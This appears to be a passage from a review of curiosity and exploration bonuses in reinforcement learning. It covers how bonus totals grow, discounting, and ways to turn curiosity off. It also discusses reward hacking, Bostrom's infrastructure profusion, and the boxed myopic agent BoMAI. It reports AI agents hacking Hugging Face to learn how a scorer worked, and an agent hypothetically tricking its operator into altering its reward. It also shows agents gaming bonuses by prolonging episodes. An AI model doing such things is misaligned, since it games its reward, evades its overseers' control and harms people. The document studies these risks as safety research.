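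Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' behaviour was. The original model varied most, followed by the agent trained across attempts and then the agent trained on single attempts. Training across attempts therefore seems to have preserved some of the model's original variety and made better use of it. It also helped with a type of simulated household chore that the agent had never trained on. The agent solved 81.0% of these chores, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

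In October 2026, Najar, Hasani and colleagues, in *METTA* (2026), reported similar behaviour in an agent that moves a point through a maze. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a hidden goal and nothing otherwise, and it gets ten episodes in the same maze. The training objective contains no exploration bonus. In the tests, the agent also took its preferred action every time, with no added randomness, so chance variation in its actions can't explain the results:

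| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive episodes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 195 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427 |

TrMRL and ECET are earlier designs with different kinds of memory. An overlap of 1 means that the agent covered exactly the same ground as in the previous episode, which TrMRL did every time. All three agents had the same reward for finding the goal, but METTA's memory let it use what it had seen to search somewhere new. Its overlap of 0.792 is still high, but some repetition is sensible because an agent that has found the goal should go straight back to it.

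Najar and colleagues added randomness to the agent's actions during training, so it could come across the goal before it had learned to search. Like the recordings of random play, the randomness got the agent started without a curiosity bonus.

### How open-ended instrumental exploration is

Unlike a novelty bonus, instrumental exploration doesn't assign value to every unfamiliar state. Its limits come from the task, how far ahead the agent looks, and how often it encounters something new that matters.

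Some tasks require only a few facts. The agent with the corridor needs just one, so it is finished once it has looked. In other tasks, such as improving a product or doing scientific research, there may always be something useful left to learn. The task also determines what information the agent seeks, which may include things its operators would rather it left alone, such as how they grade its work. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

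The effect of looking ahead is easy to calculate for the corridor. If the episodes continue indefinitely and each one counts for δ times as much as the one before, the average gain from looking is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

This comes to 1.5 points when δ is 0.6 and 9 points when δ is 0.9. Since looking subtracts 3 points, only the agent with a δ of 0.9 explores. Engineers can therefore limit instrumental exploration by lowering δ, much as they limit a novelty bonus by lowering β.

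Unlike removing a bonus that is no longer needed, lowering δ usually reduces performance, because instrumental exploration helps the agent do the task well. On Frozen Lake, removing credit for later episodes reduced the score by more than a third. On MineSweeper and Webshop, agents trained on single attempts outperformed the others when given only one try, so a short horizon is a sensible restriction for tasks that allow no second attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that the best δ varied between tasks and that a higher δ didn't always improve the final result.

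New tasks can keep an agent exploring even when each task requires little exploration. If the agent with the corridor moves to a new building every 30 episodes, it will look down one unfamiliar corridor in each, and looking will be as useful in the thousandth building as in the first. This resembles an episodic reset, except that the new building is actually unknown. An agent that handles a constant stream of different jobs may keep exploring indefinitely, even though it doesn't value novelty for its own sake and stops exploring promptly within each job.

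The agent also stops looking when getting the next piece of information would take more resources than the information is worth. If looking takes no resources, the agent may never stop. Bostrom notes that even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could go on checking its count forever if it had no better use for its resources.

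## Does a limit on each reward limit the total?

Engineers who limit an exploration bonus usually limit its size at each step. An agent can still collect an unlimited total, because enough small bonuses can add up to any amount.

The total matters when novelty competes with something else. If all the novelty an agent could still find is worth 3 points, finding it isn't worth losing 4 points of task reward. If the total of future bonuses has no limit, an agent that counts them all equally and can keep going long enough could justify giving up any amount of task reward.

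### Adding up a shrinking bonus

Suppose an agent stays in one state and receives 1/√n for the nth visit. After N visits it has collected

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N ≈ 2√N

The millionth visit pays only 0.001, but the total never levels off. A bonus that shrinks faster helps only beyond a certain point. If the nth visit pays 1/nᵖ, the total is finite only when p is greater than 1:

| Bonus for the nth visit | 100 visits | 10,000 visits | 1 million visits | Ceiling |
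|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 18.6 | 198.5 | 1,998.5 | none |
| 1/n | 5.2 | 9.8 | 14.4 | none |
| 1/n² | 1.635 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |

With 1/n², all the visits after the hundredth add about 0.01 to the total reward, so the agent is close to satiation. But even 1/n shrinks too fast for Kolter and Ng's guarantee of near-optimal behaviour, and any count bonus of this form with a finite total shrinks faster still. An engineer using these bonuses therefore can't have both a limit on the total and a guarantee of enough exploration.

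When there are several states, the agent collects most by spreading its visits evenly, because the least visited state always pays the most. With S states and T steps, the largest possible total is about

S × 2√(T/S) = 2√(ST)

For 4 states and 10,000 steps, this comes to 400, twice what the agent would get by staying in one state. The average reward per step is 0.04, and it falls towards zero as T grows, even though the total keeps rising. If a new state is always within reach, the agent can receive the full reward of 1 at every step, and the total grows in proportion to time.

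### Schedules, floors and caps

A bonus that never fades is the hardest to limit. Suppose a noisy television gives a bonus of 1 at every step and β starts at 0.1. The schedules in the table run for 10 million steps, and the exponential one again uses κ = 0.00000046.

| Rule | Total after 10 million steps | Total after 100 million steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| β stays at 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | none |
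| Linear decay to zero | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Exponential decay | 215,000 | 217,000 | 217,000 |
| Cosine decay to a floor of 0.01 | 550,000 | 1,450,000 | none |
| Constant β, cap of 0.05 per step | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | none |

Exponential decay never reduces the bonus to zero, but it limits the total to β₀/κ times the largest bonus available in one step. That limit can be high, and here it equals the reward from more than 2 million steps that each earn the largest bonus at the full starting rate.

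A floor on β lets the total intrinsic reward grow without limit if the bonus itself persists. The total grows more slowly if the bonus fades too. For example, if each of four states gives a bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit and β stays at a floor of 0.01, the agent can collect only about 400 in 100 million steps.

A cap on each step's reward only limits how fast the total grows. In Never Give Up, the floor under the reward affects the total more than the cap of L = 5 on the multiplier. With β at 0.3, an agent that stands still collects about 2,560 over the longest possible Atari episode. An ordinary count bonus with the same β would give it about 98 over the same episode.

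An engineer could also limit the total directly by stopping the bonus once the agent has collected a set amount. But an agent in front of a noisy television would use up the whole amount on static.

### How resets raise the total

An episodic reset makes the total larger. The table divides the same 10,000 steps into different numbers of episodes, again with four states and a bonus of 1/√n. The agent spreads its visits evenly within each episode:

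| Episodes | Steps per episode | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 394 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,208 |
| 100 | 100 | 3,456 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 10,000 |

With four steps per episode, every visit is a first visit and earns the full reward of 1. If episode length is fixed, ten times as many episodes give ten times the total reward. If the episodes become ten times longer instead, each one gives about three times as much. A reset therefore makes the total grow in proportion to time rather than to its square root.

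### Why information can run out

The total reward for information can be limited even without an external cap. Caron and colleagues define information gain as the drop in the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy. An agent that starts with eight equally likely hypotheses about its environment has 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no answers would identify the right one. Its gains from successive observations add up to its starting uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the expected total can't exceed 3 bits, however long the agent explores. The limit applies to the average because a misleading observation can temporarily increase the agent's uncertainty.

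The ceiling depends on the initial uncertainty being finite. An agent measuring a length with a noisy ruler, for example, can always make its estimate more precise. After many measurements, each fourfold increase in their number adds about one more bit, so the total grows very slowly but without limit.

Caron and colleagues' proof that the bonus falls to zero therefore doesn't show that the total is finite. For continuous environments, they prove that it fades at the rate

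n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the states and actions, and α measures how smooth the environment is. With d = 2 and α = 1, this is n^(−1/4), which is slower than 1/√n. The actual bonus may fade faster than the guarantee, but a bonus that shrank at exactly this rate would have no ceiling.

### The alarm and the display

An agent that learns less can also earn a larger total count bonus. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never.

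The agent's first action permanently sets the machine's mode. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play mode doesn't reveal this in advance, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, the agent can observe the alarm if it rings.

Inspecting is the more informative choice. An agent that inspects learns the rule and can then simulate the display. It can't get the answer by waiting instead, because an alarm that has been silent for a million steps might still ring later.

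Every observation has one of four labels, and the bonus for a label that the agent has seen k times before is 1/√(k + 1). After inspecting, the agent sees the same label at every step, with at most two exceptions, so its total bonus over H steps is at most 2√H + 2, or 202 for 10,000 steps. If it plays instead and keeps pressing the right button, about half of its observations have one label and the rest divide evenly between two others. Its total bonus over the same 10,000 steps is then about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total bonus skips inspection.

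For every policy, the total lies between √H and 4√H. (The upper limit is the 2√(ST) formula with four labels in place of four states.) Over unlimited time, every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step, so an agent maximizing either one would have no reason to prefer one mode to the other. An infinite total therefore doesn't create a particular incentive on its own, because the incentive depends on how the agent adds up its rewards.

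With a reward for information, inspecting is the best choice at every finite horizon. Viteri and colleagues give a silent alarm a probability of one half and make each further step of delay half as likely as the one before, so the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. Every policy collects the full 2 bits if it runs forever, because a long enough silence makes the agent almost certain.

Their results describe the best possible policies, and they trained no agents. They say that AI assistants contributed to the proofs, but the argument about the count bonus is short enough to check by hand.

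In another of their examples, a capped reward favours learning less. An agent must choose between learning four unknown bits at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. Information gain gives 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. The capped reward, which measures the total change in the agent's probabilities, gives 1.875 for learning all four bits at once but 1 for each bit learned separately, for a total of 3.

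An ordinary cap would have the same effect on information gain. If an engineer limited the reward to 1 bit per step, an agent that learned 3 bits in one step would receive 1, but it would still receive all 3 if it learned them in steps of at most 1 bit.

### The reply from discounting

A defender of external limits can point out that real agents don't add up an infinite lifetime of rewards. They maximize a discounted return, usually within one episode. If no step pays more than c, the return can't exceed

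c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

If each reward is capped at c and γ is 0.99, the discounted total is at most 100c, and rewards after the first 500 steps account for less than 1% of that maximum. Even if the undiscounted lifetime total is infinite, it gives the agent no incentive, because the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

*MONA* (2025) relies on the same idea to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. It proposes training agents only on immediate reward, with γ at 0, so that training doesn't favour plans that exploit the reward over several steps. The agent can still act with foresight because the immediate reward includes approval of actions that should turn out well later.

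Discounting keeps the total finite, but it doesn't necessarily correct the agent's preference. In the alarm environment with γ at 0.99, playing earns a discounted bonus of about 26 and inspecting earns less than 19, so the agent still does better by skipping the informative action.

Designers also choose whether novelty stops counting at the end of an episode. Burda and colleagues deliberately let it continue. They give the example of a player considering a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If losing the game reduced all future novelty to zero, she would be too cautious to try, even though she could start again. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained on novelty alone explored more rooms when their return continued past "game over". The advantage was smaller when the agents also trained on the score.

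### When training looks further ahead than the agent

Even a discount factor (γ) of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained an agent to play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. With γ at 0, the agent should ignore the next reward and defect.

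Agents trained in the ordinary way defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the highest-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own training still did not account for future rewards, but the outer loop copied cooperative agents because they had higher rewards when it compared them.

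This happened even when the outer loop compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the agents are compared. The same correlation can distort Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action, even without an outer loop. In three of five Q-learning runs with γ at 0, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

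Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. The outer loop improved the system's predictions of what users would click, but made users' interests change faster and further. As a remedy, they moved the agents between copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one agent's actions would go to another. This nearly always removed the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

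These experiments show that limiting an agent's horizon doesn't always limit the horizon of the whole training process, though none of them used a novelty bonus and the simplest agents had only one adjustable number. This matters for curiosity because engineers may use outer loops to tune it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest adjusting β with population-based training, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's evolutionary search for reward schedules was also an outer loop.

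The risk depends on how the outer loop scores agents. The evolutionary search scored them only on task reward, so it did not directly select for agents that collected novelty over long periods. If the score also included the bonus, the outer loop could select for such agents, however short each agent's own horizon was.

### Staying alive to collect the bonus

Ending the return with the episode also gives the agent an incentive to prolong it, because an agent that receives a steady bonus of r per step loses all later bonuses when the episode ends. With γ at 0.99, ten more steps are worth 9.6r and 500 more are worth 99r.

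For example, some agents in the maze with flickering walls, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues call Random Disco Maze, moved back and forth between two squares. They had learned to avoid the walls because they could keep collecting the bonus as long as they stayed alive.

One of these agents used an episodic memory with an untrained network. The reset would have made everything in the next maze count as new, but the agent's return included only rewards from the current maze, so it had nothing to gain from moving on. The other agent used random network distillation, which has no reset, so the reset isn't the only possible cause. An agent can gain by prolonging an episode whenever it has a lasting source of novelty and its return excludes rewards from later episodes.

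Survival can also help with the task. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up without the game's score, it still averaged 383 points on *Breakout*, compared with about 30 for a human, because its exploratory policy had learned to survive.

Letting the return continue into the next episode, as Burda and colleagues do, would weaken the incentive to prolong an episode. But combined with an episodic reset, it could give the agent an incentive to end episodes early. In the four-state example, the reward averages 0.12 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps and 1 per step in episodes of four. An agent that could restart at will would collect the most reward by restarting every four steps. Burda and colleagues warn of a similar problem with task rewards, where an agent could collect points near the start of a game, lose on purpose and repeat.

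## Does the behaviour stop when the bonus is withdrawn?

Switching off a bonus limits an agent's curiosity only if the agent also stops exploring. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues doubted that it would, so they gave Never Give Up a separate exploitative policy. They wrote that the agent's value function directly encodes the exploratory behaviour, so the behaviour "cannot be easily turned off".

A value function is the agent's estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. The agent uses these estimates to choose actions, and rewards affect its choices only by updating the estimates. Suppose an agent at a fork has learned that the left path leads to 1 point of task reward and the right path to novelty bonuses worth 3 points. If an engineer withdraws the bonus by setting β to zero, the right path earns nothing, but the agent's estimate for it is still 3. If each visit moves the estimate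 a tenth of the way towards the reward received, the agent goes right eleven more times before the estimate drops below 1.

Once training has ended, an agent with a single policy normally receives no further updates, so changing β has no effect on its behaviour.

"Turning curiosity off" can therefore mean three things. Engineers can set β to zero and keep training until the agent unlearns its habits. They can train a second policy with β = 0 alongside the curious one, and run that instead. Or they can discard the curious policy and train a new one on the data it collected, using only the task's reward.

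Forbes, Wang and colleagues withdrew the bonus during training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a linear decay schedule. Scores collapsed as the bonus approached zero, so the agents' behaviour clearly changed. But the scores alone don't show whether the agents stopped exploring or kept exploring with less success.

### One network with the bonus on and off

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the effect of turning off the intrinsic bonus by running the same Never Give Up network with β at 0 and at 0.3 throughout training.

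The exploratory and exploitative policies scored nearly the same on *Q\*bert* and many other games, but they behaved very differently on *Pitfall!* and *Beam Rider*. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the exploratory policy scored higher.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues interpret the *Q\*bert* result as both policies learning to pursue points. The exploitative policy could instead still be exploring, but their interpretation seems more likely because the learning curve also closely matched that of R2D2, the agent Never Give Up is based on, which has no bonus.

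On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent performed worse with curiosity switched off. To score more than about 16,000 points, an agent has to reach the second level. This takes many actions that bring no immediate gain and sometimes can't be undone. The exploitative policy has to connect those actions with points that arrive much later, while the exploratory policy earns a bonus along the way.

Games where points come often allow another comparison. The first column of figures shows the same algorithm without a bonus:

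| Game | No bonus | One policy, bonus always on | Exploitative policy, one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Q\*bert* | 415,600 | 684,700 | 465,800 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| *Space Invaders* | 35,000 | 43,000 | 44,600 |
| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

Turning off the bonus clearly worked in *Pong*. But in *Q\*bert*, *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, a single policy that kept its bonus beat the exploitative policy, so there was no reason to turn curiosity off in those games if only the score mattered.

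These results are all scores, which measure exploration only indirectly. A difference in score shows that two policies behave differently, but policies can also behave differently and score the same. A policy with β = 0 could still look into every side room and lose very few points if the detours were short.

### The coin that ends the episode

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a small test called "random coin" for Agent57. The agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. A policy for earning the point should go straight to the coin, while a policy for collecting novelty should avoid it and visit all the other squares.

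Even a small β creates this conflict. Suppose the agent is next to the coin, each new square gives a bonus of 1, and the agent could reach a new square on each of the next 200 steps. With γ at 0.99, those squares are worth about 87β, so the agent does better by avoiding the coin whenever β is above roughly 0.012.

When one network learned both policies, the exploitative policy got worse at reaching the coin as the largest β in the family increased, even though its own reward never included the bonus. The network had difficulty producing small values for one policy and much larger ones for another.

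Agent57's separate networks for task reward and novelty avoid this by splitting the estimate in two:

Q = Q_task + β · Q_novelty

Here Q is the estimated value of an action. When β is 0, the second term disappears, so the agent's expected gain from novelty can't influence its choice. This made the exploitative policy far less sensitive to the size of the bonus. On a set of ten difficult games, removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its performance by more than 20%.

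Deleting the novelty term from a curious policy's formula would not be enough to make the agent seek out the coin. Each policy has its own Q_task, which estimates the task reward that policy will go on to collect. Because the curious policy avoids the coin, its Q_task is about 0 for every move from two squares away. Without the novelty term, the agent would take the coin if it were next to it, but would have no basis for choosing a move from farther away. The exploitative policy works because its own estimates assume that it will keep heading for the coin.

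The conflict also depends on the coin ending the episode, because otherwise both policies could begin by collecting it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues see the same problem in *Surround*, where trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the starting position. A player who wanders around keeps seeing new positions.

### When the agent operates the switch

Never Give Up's reported scores all come from the policy with β = 0. Agent57's selector instead uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among 32 policies. After each episode, it records the game score without the bonus. It gives more weight to policies that have scored well recently, and some to those it has rarely tried.

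During training, the selector uses data from the last 160 episodes and chooses at random half the time. A separate selector for evaluation uses data from the last 3,600 episodes and chooses at random only 1% of the time.

On *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *Jamesbond*, the evaluation selector mostly chose curious policies at first, then shifted towards more exploitative ones. A decay schedule is meant to produce the same shift, but here it happened without anyone having to guess when exploration would be finished. On *Hero*, the selector generally chose a high β throughout.

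The novelty reward may not have been what helped on *Hero*. Policies with a higher β also have shorter time horizons, so the selector may have favoured them for the short horizon rather than the high β.

A selector that maximizes score will turn curiosity off only when curiosity lowers the score. Engineers who want it off for another reason, such as safety, have to override the selector and fix the policy at β = 0. Doing so would probably lower the score on a game like *Hero*, which gives them a reason to leave curiosity on.

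### A policy that learns from the explorer's data

In Never Give Up, the exploitative policy also plays the game. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) separates the two roles more completely. Only the curious policy acts during training, and a second policy learns from its experience using only the task's reward.

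One test, called Hallway, is designed to make exploring conflict with scoring. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and earns 1 point for reaching a goal to the right, plus another point for every 10 steps it stays there. It loses 0.01 points each time it moves right or stays still, and nothing when it moves left. In some versions, the corridor continues past the goal.

The table compares one curious policy with a separate exploitative policy. Both use the same learning algorithm and a count bonus. The scores are averages over the whole of training, so they also reflect how fast the agent learned:

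| Squares to the goal, and beyond it | One curious policy | Separate exploitative policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 20 and 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 30 and 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| 30 and 30 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

The separate policy did better in three of the four longer corridors. In DeepSea, a second test where exploring leads towards the reward, it did worse at three of five sizes. These results fit the idea that withdrawing a bonus helps most when seeking novelty conflicts with the task, but they vary a lot and each comes from only five runs.

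In the shortest corridors, ordinary behaviour can easily look like leftover curiosity. Schäfer and colleagues saw many agents reach the goal and then step back and forth beside it, which scores exactly 0.85. By the rules of the task, staying put would have scored about 1.8. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that the small penalty for standing still kept the agents from discovering that it scores higher overall.

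A bonus removed from a policy's reward still influences the data that policy learns from. Schäfer and colleagues tried bonus coefficients from 0.01 to 100. In the smallest DeepSea task, two of their three decoupled algorithms, which train a separate exploitative policy, came close to the best score at almost every setting. In Hallway, all the algorithms, including the decoupled ones, learned little at very high or very low settings. If the explorer rarely stays at the goal, the exploitative policy has few examples to show that staying is worthwhile.

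They also varied how fast the bonus fades, by adding between 0.01 and 100 to the visit count with each visit. If the count starts at zero, this is the same as changing the size of the bonus, because 1/√(100n) is a tenth of 1/√n. The tests with prediction-error bonuses are better evidence about fading, because those tests varied how quickly the predictor learns. The decoupled algorithms were again more robust overall, but still sensitive in Hallway.

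In another experiment, the explorer received no task reward. It never scored well in the smallest DeepSea task, but the policy trained on its data solved the task. This is good evidence that a policy can learn from a curious agent without copying its behaviour.

The method becomes unstable when the two policies differ too much. Training has to correct for the fact that the explorer chose the actions, and it does so by weighting each example by

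(exploitative policy's probability of the action) / (explorer's probability of the action)

If the exploitative policy would take an action 90% of the time and the explorer takes it 1% of the time, each example of that action counts 90 times, so a few rare examples can dominate training. Schäfer and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps the two policies similar. This solution is awkward for someone trying to remove curiosity, because the penalty can pull the exploitative policy towards the curious explorer. It can also pull the explorer towards the exploitative policy, and the direction matters a great deal. Schäfer and colleagues tried both.

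### Starting again from the recorded data

The most thorough way to withdraw a bonus is to keep only the explorer's data. In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wait until exploration has finished, then train a new policy from scratch on all the recorded experience, using only the task's reward.

In the simplest example, a wall stands between the agent and its goal. The agent's initial demonstrations all go over the wall, but the best route goes under it. Without a bonus, the agent stays near the demonstrated route. With a count bonus and a coefficient of 5, it finds ways under the wall, but the bonus is so large that its best policy doesn't aim for the goal. None of its recorded attempts follows a perfect route, but the retrained policy still learns the best route by combining useful parts of them.

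Waiting for the bonus to fade would not have been a reliable alternative to withdrawing it. Mark and colleagues found that the average random network distillation bonus didn't approach zero in either of two simulated robot tasks. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, the bonus rose over time. An agent trained with such a bonus keeps being rewarded for exploring even after it has collected enough data to learn the task well.

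The fairest comparison of scores comes from two walking tasks, since both agents in each row explored with the same bonus. The figures are the percentage of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Curious policy | Policy retrained on task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 18 | 48 |
| Two-legged runner | 37 | 98 |

In some runs, the retrained policy learned to reach the goal even though the curious policy did not. During retraining, the agent also saw successful steps more often than they occurred in the data, so removing the bonus may not explain all of the improvement.

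Another possible explanation is that a new network learns better, because one that has trained for a long time can get stuck on what it learned first. Mark and colleagues tested this by retraining new networks with the bonus left in. They froze the bonus calculation at that point in training so that the bonus would not fade while the new policy learned. These policies did much worse than those retrained without the bonus, so starting with a new network was not enough without also removing the bonus from the reward.

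Retraining also has to be pessimistic, which means not giving high values to actions that the data don't support. Unlike an agent that is still playing, one that learns only from recordings can't try an action it has overrated and discover the mistake, so its errors may grow. When Mark and colleagues used a standard method without this caution on the same data, the value estimates exploded and the policy failed.

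Pessimism probably also makes retraining more effective at stopping the behaviour, because it discourages the unfamiliar actions that a novelty bonus encourages. But somebody still has to run the curious agent to collect the data, then train a second policy. Mark and colleagues think the extra computing is worthwhile when gathering data is expensive.

### Whether a rewarded habit becomes a value

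All these methods treat curiosity as a product of the current training reward. But an agent trained on novelty bonuses for long enough might come to want novelty for its own sake. People seem to work a bit like this, since they explore caves and solve crosswords even though doing so won't get them food. A capable AI might likewise come to value its intrinsic rewards more than the task it was built for. Withdrawing the bonus would then come too late to stop the behaviour.

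Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, but doesn't automatically make the agent want reward.

His example is an AI that learns to put trash in a bin, with a person pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. If it later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and it would put away less trash. Since its training has made it care about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

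Turner argues that even if training selects the agents that get the most reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well in training as one that seeks reward. He accepts that capable agents may care about reward to some extent, but doesn't expect it to be their main motive.

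If Turner is right and the agent doesn't care about its bonus, withdrawing the bonus may do less to stop the behaviour. An agent that opens doors to collect bonuses should stop once it learns that doors no longer yield them, while one that opens doors out of habit has no such reason to stop. But the habitual agent also has no reason to get the bonus switched back on, as an agent that wants the bonus would.

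Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Burda and colleagues used one of these methods to train their agents with random network distillation. Never Give Up and Agent57 instead choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

An agent like Agent57 and a policy-gradient agent respond differently once the bonus is gone. Suppose that glancing behind a door takes no time and doesn't affect the task. As training continues without the bonus, an agent like Agent57 lowers its estimate for glancing until it values glancing and not glancing equally. A policy-gradient agent that glances 95% of the time will, on average, keep doing so, because glancing earns exactly as much as not glancing. If a glance took one step and the discount factor γ were 0.99, the delay would reduce the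 value of future reward by about 1%, and training would weakly discourage the habit.

So a late cut in β should work well against exploration that interferes with the task, but badly against exploration that doesn't. Retraining from scratch largely avoids this problem because the new network never had the habit, though it could still learn some of it from the explorer's data.

Turner's argument is also less certain for language models. His trash-collecting AI has never had thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards and curiosity before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this affects his argument.

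An experiment could help to separate these accounts. Engineers could train an agent with a novelty bonus, stop all training, and then let it choose between an unfamiliar room and a familiar one, when it knows that only the familiar one pays the bonus. An agent that wants the bonus should choose the familiar room, and an agent that has come to value new places should choose the unfamiliar one. The engineers would also need to test an agent that never had a bonus, because some exploration is useful for the task anyway. The experiments on Never Give Up, decoupled training and retraining rely mainly on task scores, which can't distinguish these cases.

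## Does a limited reward mean limited conduct?

Capping an agent's reward doesn't limit what the agent will do to get it. Suppose an agent's only reward is a novelty bonus of β points for entering a locked room. If picking the lock works 99% of the time and breaking down the wall works 99.9% of the time, the agent gets more reward on average by breaking down the wall. Lowering β doesn't help, because 0.999β is more than 0.99β for any positive β. The size of the bonus matters only if the agent's reward also includes something that breaking down the wall would reduce.

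### Making sure of the paperclips

An agent can also keep spending resources to make sure of a reward it has probably already earned, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The agent could have imagined making them, or its memories could be false, so it may always expect more reward from continuing than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, makes the same point with ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, where an AI puts most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, in a way that harms people.

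Suppose success earns 1 point, the agent starts with a 10% chance of having failed, and each check and repair cuts that chance to a tenth:

| Checks so far | Chance of failure | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.00009 |

All the checks together can never add more than 0.1 points. But each one adds something, so an agent with no more rewarding action available has no reason to stop checking.

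The usual reply is that real agents incur penalties for acting. If each check subtracts 0.001 points, this agent stops after two. The penalty has to be part of the agent's own reward, because harm to other people won't stop it otherwise. A deadline also helps. If the paperclips only have to exist by noon, checking after noon can't improve the agent's result, although the agent might still use everything it can get before then. Engineers could also build an agent that accepts the first plan with a 95% chance of success. Such an agent can stop early, but its first acceptable plan might be extravagant.

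The checking problem applies less directly to exploration bonuses, because the agent receives the bonus as soon as it reaches somewhere new and has nothing left to verify. It can still take harmful routes to get there, as in the example of the wall.

### An agent with no reason to seek outside power

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, make the best theoretical case that limiting a reward can limit conduct. They describe an idealized agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which maximizes only the reward of its current episode. Its operators isolate it so that nothing it does can affect the outside world until the episode is over. By then the episode's rewards are settled, so the agent can't increase them by gaining power in the outside world.

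BoMAI explores for whole episodes at a time, and during those episodes a human mentor chooses its actions. The probability of exploring is

p = min{1, η · IG}

where IG is the information the agent expects to gain from the episode if the mentor takes over, and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that if you square this probability in every episode and add up the results, the expected total is finite.

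The proof works because an agent with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. Each episode yields at least p × IG of information on average, which is at least p²/η. Suppose η is 1 and the agent starts with 20 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over the agent's initial beliefs, the values of p² across all episodes add up to at most 20, so p can be 10% or higher in at most 2,000 episodes on average.

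Exploration can fade in this way without ever ending. If p were 1/i in the ith episode, its squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of exploratory episodes would still grow without limit, reaching about 14 after a million episodes.

The main assumption behind these results is that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Given this, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The assumption also makes the agent impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

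The safety result needs a second assumption, because BoMAI has to learn that outside events can't change its reward. BoMAI might hypothesize that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the episode. An agent that believed the second hypothesis might try to trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen.

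Cohen and colleagues therefore give less initial weight to hypotheses that use more memory to predict rewards during an episode. The weight is proportional to bˡ, where l is the number of memory cells and b is between 0 and 1. With b at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

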